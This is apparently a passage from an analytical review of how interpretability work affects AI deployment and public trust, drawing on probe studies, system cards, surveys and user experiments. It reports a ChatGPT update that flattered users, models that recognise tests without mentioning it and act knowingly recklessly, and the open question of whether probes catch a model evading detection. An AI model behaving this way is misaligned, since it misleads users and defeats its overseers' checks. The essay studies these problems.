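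Google has added probes to the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits this work to a team called Gemini Introspection, working with the paper's researchers. Nanda's team, also at Google DeepMind, found that simple probes beat classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, and the simpler method is the one that reached a major product. Using a probe doesn't require understanding the circuits behind the signal it detects.

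*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes for detecting users seeking help with cyberattacks. The current system applies one fixed policy to one model. Covering another danger, such as biological weapons, would require new training data, a clear policy and separate tests. The researchers do not yet know how well their probes would transfer to other deployed systems.

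A language model supplied the training labels for these probes, and the researchers excluded passages it had not labelled from both training and testing. If those passages were the hardest to judge, the probes would look more accurate in the tests than they would be in use. The experiments also cover only misuse directed by a user. It is still unknown whether such probes would work on a model that was itself trying to avoid detection, so their success against misuse provides little evidence about whether deceptive models can be detected, as Amodei hopes.

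### The flattering ChatGPT update

As far as is publicly known, none of these tools helped find or fix the flattery in the ChatGPT update that Goodfire and Potts both discuss. OpenAI released the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreement. Together, the changes appear to have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's standard tests and a small trial with users gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

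Goodfire may be right that tools for examining a model's internals would have helped. A developer could compare the old and new models along a persona vector for sycophancy, and a large increase would be a warning even if users liked the new version. However, Anthropic did not publish such vectors until later that year. A simpler test would have been to ask both versions what they thought of some bad ideas and count how often each version praised them.

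OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and the user trial than to its testers' sense that something was off. It might have set aside an unfamiliar signal from inside the model just as easily, unless it had agreed beforehand how strong a signal must be to delay a release.

### Effects on release decisions

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it for defensive cybersecurity, largely because researchers had found through testing that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not mention the features or the verbalizer when explaining its decision.

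In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The signs of unspoken test awareness and of knowingly reckless behaviour were already public by then.

It is hard to know how much any one finding influences such judgements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card from November, argues that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides largely by intuition whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But if the final decision rests on intuition, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been different without the interpretability work.

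Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing careful, and a striking example of a hidden motive is more likely to reach a system card than inconclusive probing. Published evidence could also understate interpretability's contribution, since a finding that led a developer to abandon a model might never become public. But Anthropic has published results that count against its tools, including the noisy probe and the failure to trace reckless behaviour to particular features.

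In most of the published cases, someone noticed odd behaviour and then used the model's internals to explain it. The main exceptions are unspoken test awareness and the training sessions flagged by feature monitoring. Developers could make the value of such monitoring much clearer by reporting how many serious faults it found that behavioural tests had missed, how many of its alarms were false, and which releases it delayed.

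## Surveys and user studies of expectations, trust and fear

In 2023 most AI researchers doubted that users of AI systems would soon be able to find out why those systems make the choices they do. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 912 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 could "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". The question defined true reasons as a correct account of how the AI decided, in terms people can understand, whether or not the decision itself was right.

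| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% as published, probably 25% |
| Unlikely (10% to 40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40% to 60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60% to 90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

The shares come from *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary by AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey. They add up to 80%. The 5% for "very unlikely" is probably a misprint for 25%, which would bring the total to 100% and fit the median answer, "unlikely".

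The question is about ordinary users and an AI that explains itself, so a researcher who expected specialists to trace circuits through most models by 2028 could still have answered "very unlikely". About 650 respondents answered a related question, whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and their median answer was an even chance. That is more hopeful, but the date is fifteen years later and "some systems" is an easier standard than "typical systems".

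These forecasts may also be unstable. The survey took place in October 2023, well before Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts, and only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Their estimate of when machines will have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The estimate also varied with the question format, from 17 years away when respondents had to name a year for a given probability to 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for particular years.

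### Doubts about feasibility and doubts about usefulness

A researcher can think interpretability would be very useful and still expect it to fail. The closest evidence about its perceived usefulness is a question about safety research that 1,329 people answered. About 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, and about half of those wanted much more. The question's first example of such research was making machine learning easier for people to interpret, to improve safety and robustness. But the other examples included formal verification and policy research, so a respondent could have supported safety research as a whole while expecting little from interpretability.

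Grace and colleagues did not ask whether understanding networks would make them more capable. They asked about the effects of researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, training data, funding and better algorithms on AI progress. A finding about a model's internals might lead to a better algorithm, as it did with registers, but we can't tell from the answers how often respondents thought this happened.

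Few researchers put opacity at the top of their worries. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses from 4,260 researchers who completed a survey in the summer of 2024. One question asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into categories, sometimes placing one answer in several:

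| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| The "black box" | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 140 people raised concerns about the black box, a category that included explainability, interpretability and transparency. One of them wrote, "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." More people worried about the public misunderstanding AI than about the black box.

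The low figure may understate concern about opaque models, because each researcher could name only one main worry. Opacity also underlies some answers in other categories. For example, one person feared handing important decisions to AI without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests, which the team classed under alignment and control. A tool that could determine whether a model was aligned would address that fear.

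### What the public fears

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Interpretability can reduce these concerns only if they relate to how models work.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with the British public, whose views came from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service. Most of these are harms that people cause by using AI. A probe might help a developer catch a criminal who asks a chatbot for help, but understanding all of a model's circuits would not give people control over their personal data.

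Opacity does matter to the public in a narrower way. Another British survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked people to choose between statements that traded off a system's accuracy against an explanation of its decisions. On average the public cared more about explanations than the researchers did. But someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan may be satisfied with a list of the factors that counted against them and have no interest in superposition.

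Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far concerns about AI's future risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If these researchers are right, better explanations should make people calmer. O'Donovan and colleagues are sceptical of the researchers' view, because scientists have often blamed mistrust of other technologies on ignorance, and social research has found that explanation flawed.

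The evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers worry more about AI than the public does. 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. But a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan's team cite, found that AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits (40.9% compared with 21.2%). In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. Those who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher probabilities.

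AI researchers have not obviously become less worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the wording differs too much for the two figures to show a trend.

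None of this shows how understanding affects fear. People who like AI are more likely to work in it, and their income may then depend on it. Most AI researchers also do not understand how large models work internally, so comparing them with the public cannot show how people would feel if someone did. No published study appears to have tested whether a scientific understanding of neural networks makes people less afraid of them.

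### Explanations and reliance

Much more research addresses the narrower question of how people respond when an AI explains a single recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beer and books were favourable, and answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave recommendations, with explanations for some participants. People did better with the AI than without it, but the explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

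An average can hide such an effect. For example, suppose an AI labels 100 reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 80 right. The user either accepts each label or chooses the opposite one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong labels accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Final answers that are right | 76 | 76 |

Without explanations, the user accepts 64 correct labels and overrules 12 wrong ones, making 76 correct decisions. With explanations, the user accepts 72 correct labels but overrules only four wrong ones, again making 76 correct decisions. A study that measured only accuracy would find no change, although the user now catches a third as many of the AI's mistakes. If those mistakes were rare but dangerous, the explanations would have done harm.

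In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how the formula weighted each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of a formula with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when the formula had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

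A later review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments. It found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI systems performed together. The average covers many kinds of tasks and explanations, so some explanations may improve performance while others reduce it.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) tested something closer to Sharkey and colleagues' standard of understanding, the ability to predict what a network will do. Participants tried to predict the behaviour of Vicki, a model that answers questions about pictures. Seeing Vicki's answers to earlier questions made it more predictable, but explanations of how it reached its answers, such as maps of the parts of the picture it relied on, did not.

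Most of these explanations are much cruder than those mechanistic interpretability aims for. Maps of important regions can look plausible even for a network with random weights, so it is no surprise that they fail to help. A faithful explanation might do better, but it would have the same problem if users stopped checking because they had been given an explanation.

### Showing users a chatbot's traits in advance

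*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) did give ordinary users information from inside a language model. Many services let people create a chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its personality. These people often cannot tell how the chatbot will turn out, and an instruction to be supportive may produce one that never disagrees. The researchers built a tool that measures the prompt's effect on the model before the chatbot has said anything. Pataranutaporn compares it to a brain scan in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), published when the team presented the work at a conference that July.

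Like Anthropic's preventative steering, the tool uses persona vectors, with one for each of eight pairs of opposite traits, including empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic and honest, and hallucinatory and truthful. If a holds the activations at the last token of the prompt and b is the persona vector, the score for the trait is

s = (a · b)/|b|

which measures how far the activations extend in the vector's direction. With the earlier vector for malice, (0.8, 0), a prompt that produces activations of (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The tool divides each score by the highest that extreme prompts reached for that trait, then displays the results as a ring of coloured wedges.

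Eighty Americans each used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to design a companion chatbot that would give emotional support through difficult times. They predicted its traits, and then 42 of them saw the diagram while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to the chatbot and could change the prompt as often as they liked.

People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more honest, factual and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. They made these predictions before seeing the diagram, so the results show a need for such a tool but not that it helps.

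| Measure after the conversation | With diagram | Without diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |
| Satisfaction with its character (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Different prompts tried | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages exchanged | 8.19 | 9.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. Participants who had seen the diagram rated themselves no better able to predict unintended behaviour than those who had not. Karny and colleagues did not have participants predict the traits again, so the study can't show whether their predictions became more accurate. The two groups' final chatbots also had similar trait scores.

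The result for trust is weak. Its p-value was 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it was one of ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the ten would pass the threshold 40% of the time. The group shown the diagram had also reported slightly more trust beforehand, and its trust did not rise significantly more than the other group's.

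It is also unclear how much of the mismatch between the users' predictions and the scores came from errors in the scores. To check the scores, the team had another model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The tool was therefore least reliable for some of the traits that matter most to safety. The check also compared the scores only with what the prompts asked for, so it did not test whether they matched how the chatbots behaved in conversation.

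Users still liked the tool, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. In at least one case it gave a useful warning. A participant had explicitly asked for honesty, the diagram indicated that the chatbot did not prioritize it, and the chatbot then said something false. The researchers suggest that creating an emotional support companion may have been too easy a task, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable one. In a harder test, users would have to find and repair a chatbot with a dangerous trait.

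### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

An explanation that improves what people can do is better evidence of understanding than one they merely like. The clearest attempt to produce such an explanation comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by learning only from games against itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers looked in the network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four top grandmasters.

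The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They kept only concepts that were informative, which they tested by teaching them to another AI system, and new, which they tested by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. They had no words for these concepts, so they taught each one to the grandmasters through chess positions in which it determined the best move. The grandmasters first solved some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's choices and some of the continuations it had considered, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts.

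All four players improved after studying. This suggests that at least some of what a network knows beyond human experts is not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, since people could learn to use it. But the sample is very small. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study compared each player's score with their own earlier score, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. A second group that spent the same time on ordinary puzzles would have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning what the network knows.

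The players may also have learned to find the moves without fully knowing why they work. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes an extract from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, notes that the grandmasters' comments suggested some explicit understanding, but that it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. Been Kim, the DeepMind researcher behind the project, borrows the idea of a zone of proximal development from education. The zone covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A concept far outside it might be impossible to teach this way.

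Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would want to explain their methods to colleagues as well as use them. According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, whose research applies AI to physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the purpose of physics is to understand the world from first principles. But he thinks other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

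Krenn worries that physicists would lose understanding, which they value for itself, not that the solutions would be wrong. Physicists could test a formula against experiments and have good reasons to rely on it without knowing why it works, just as anyone can see that AlphaZero is strong by watching it win. AI safety is different because a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence about a model that might behave differently when the stakes are higher.

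### Being reassured and having good reason to be

Trust is warranted when people trust a reliable system more than a faulty one, but a persuasive explanation can raise trust in both equally. An experimenter could test for this by giving some users a sound chatbot and others one with a hidden flaw, then checking whether an explanation widens the difference in trust. In the study by Karny and colleagues, participants designed similar chatbots with and without the diagram, so any extra trust did not reflect a better chatbot.

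A tool that works properly should also frighten people sometimes. Suppose again that an audit of 1,000 models catches 80 of the 100 flawed ones and also flags 90 sound ones. Before the audit, a well-informed person would think any given model had a 10% chance of being flawed.

| Audit result | Models | Flawed models | Chance that a model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| Passed | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
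| All models | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The audit gives people who use one of the 830 models that passed good reason to worry less, and people who use one of the 170 flagged models good reason to worry much more. The average stays at 10% until developers fix or withdraw the flawed models. Learning the true figure would calm someone who had believed that half of all models were flawed, but it would make someone who had believed that none were more afraid.

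For many readers, Anthropic's findings about released models are of the second kind. Someone who took Claude's good test scores at face value would have reason to be less confident after learning that the model can recognise tests without mentioning it. The discovery did not change the risk, and Anthropic could only begin to correct for it once its researchers knew. If the public treats such reports as proof that a company's models are unusually dangerous, developers will have a reason to publish fewer of them, and people may then feel safer only because they hear less about the risks.
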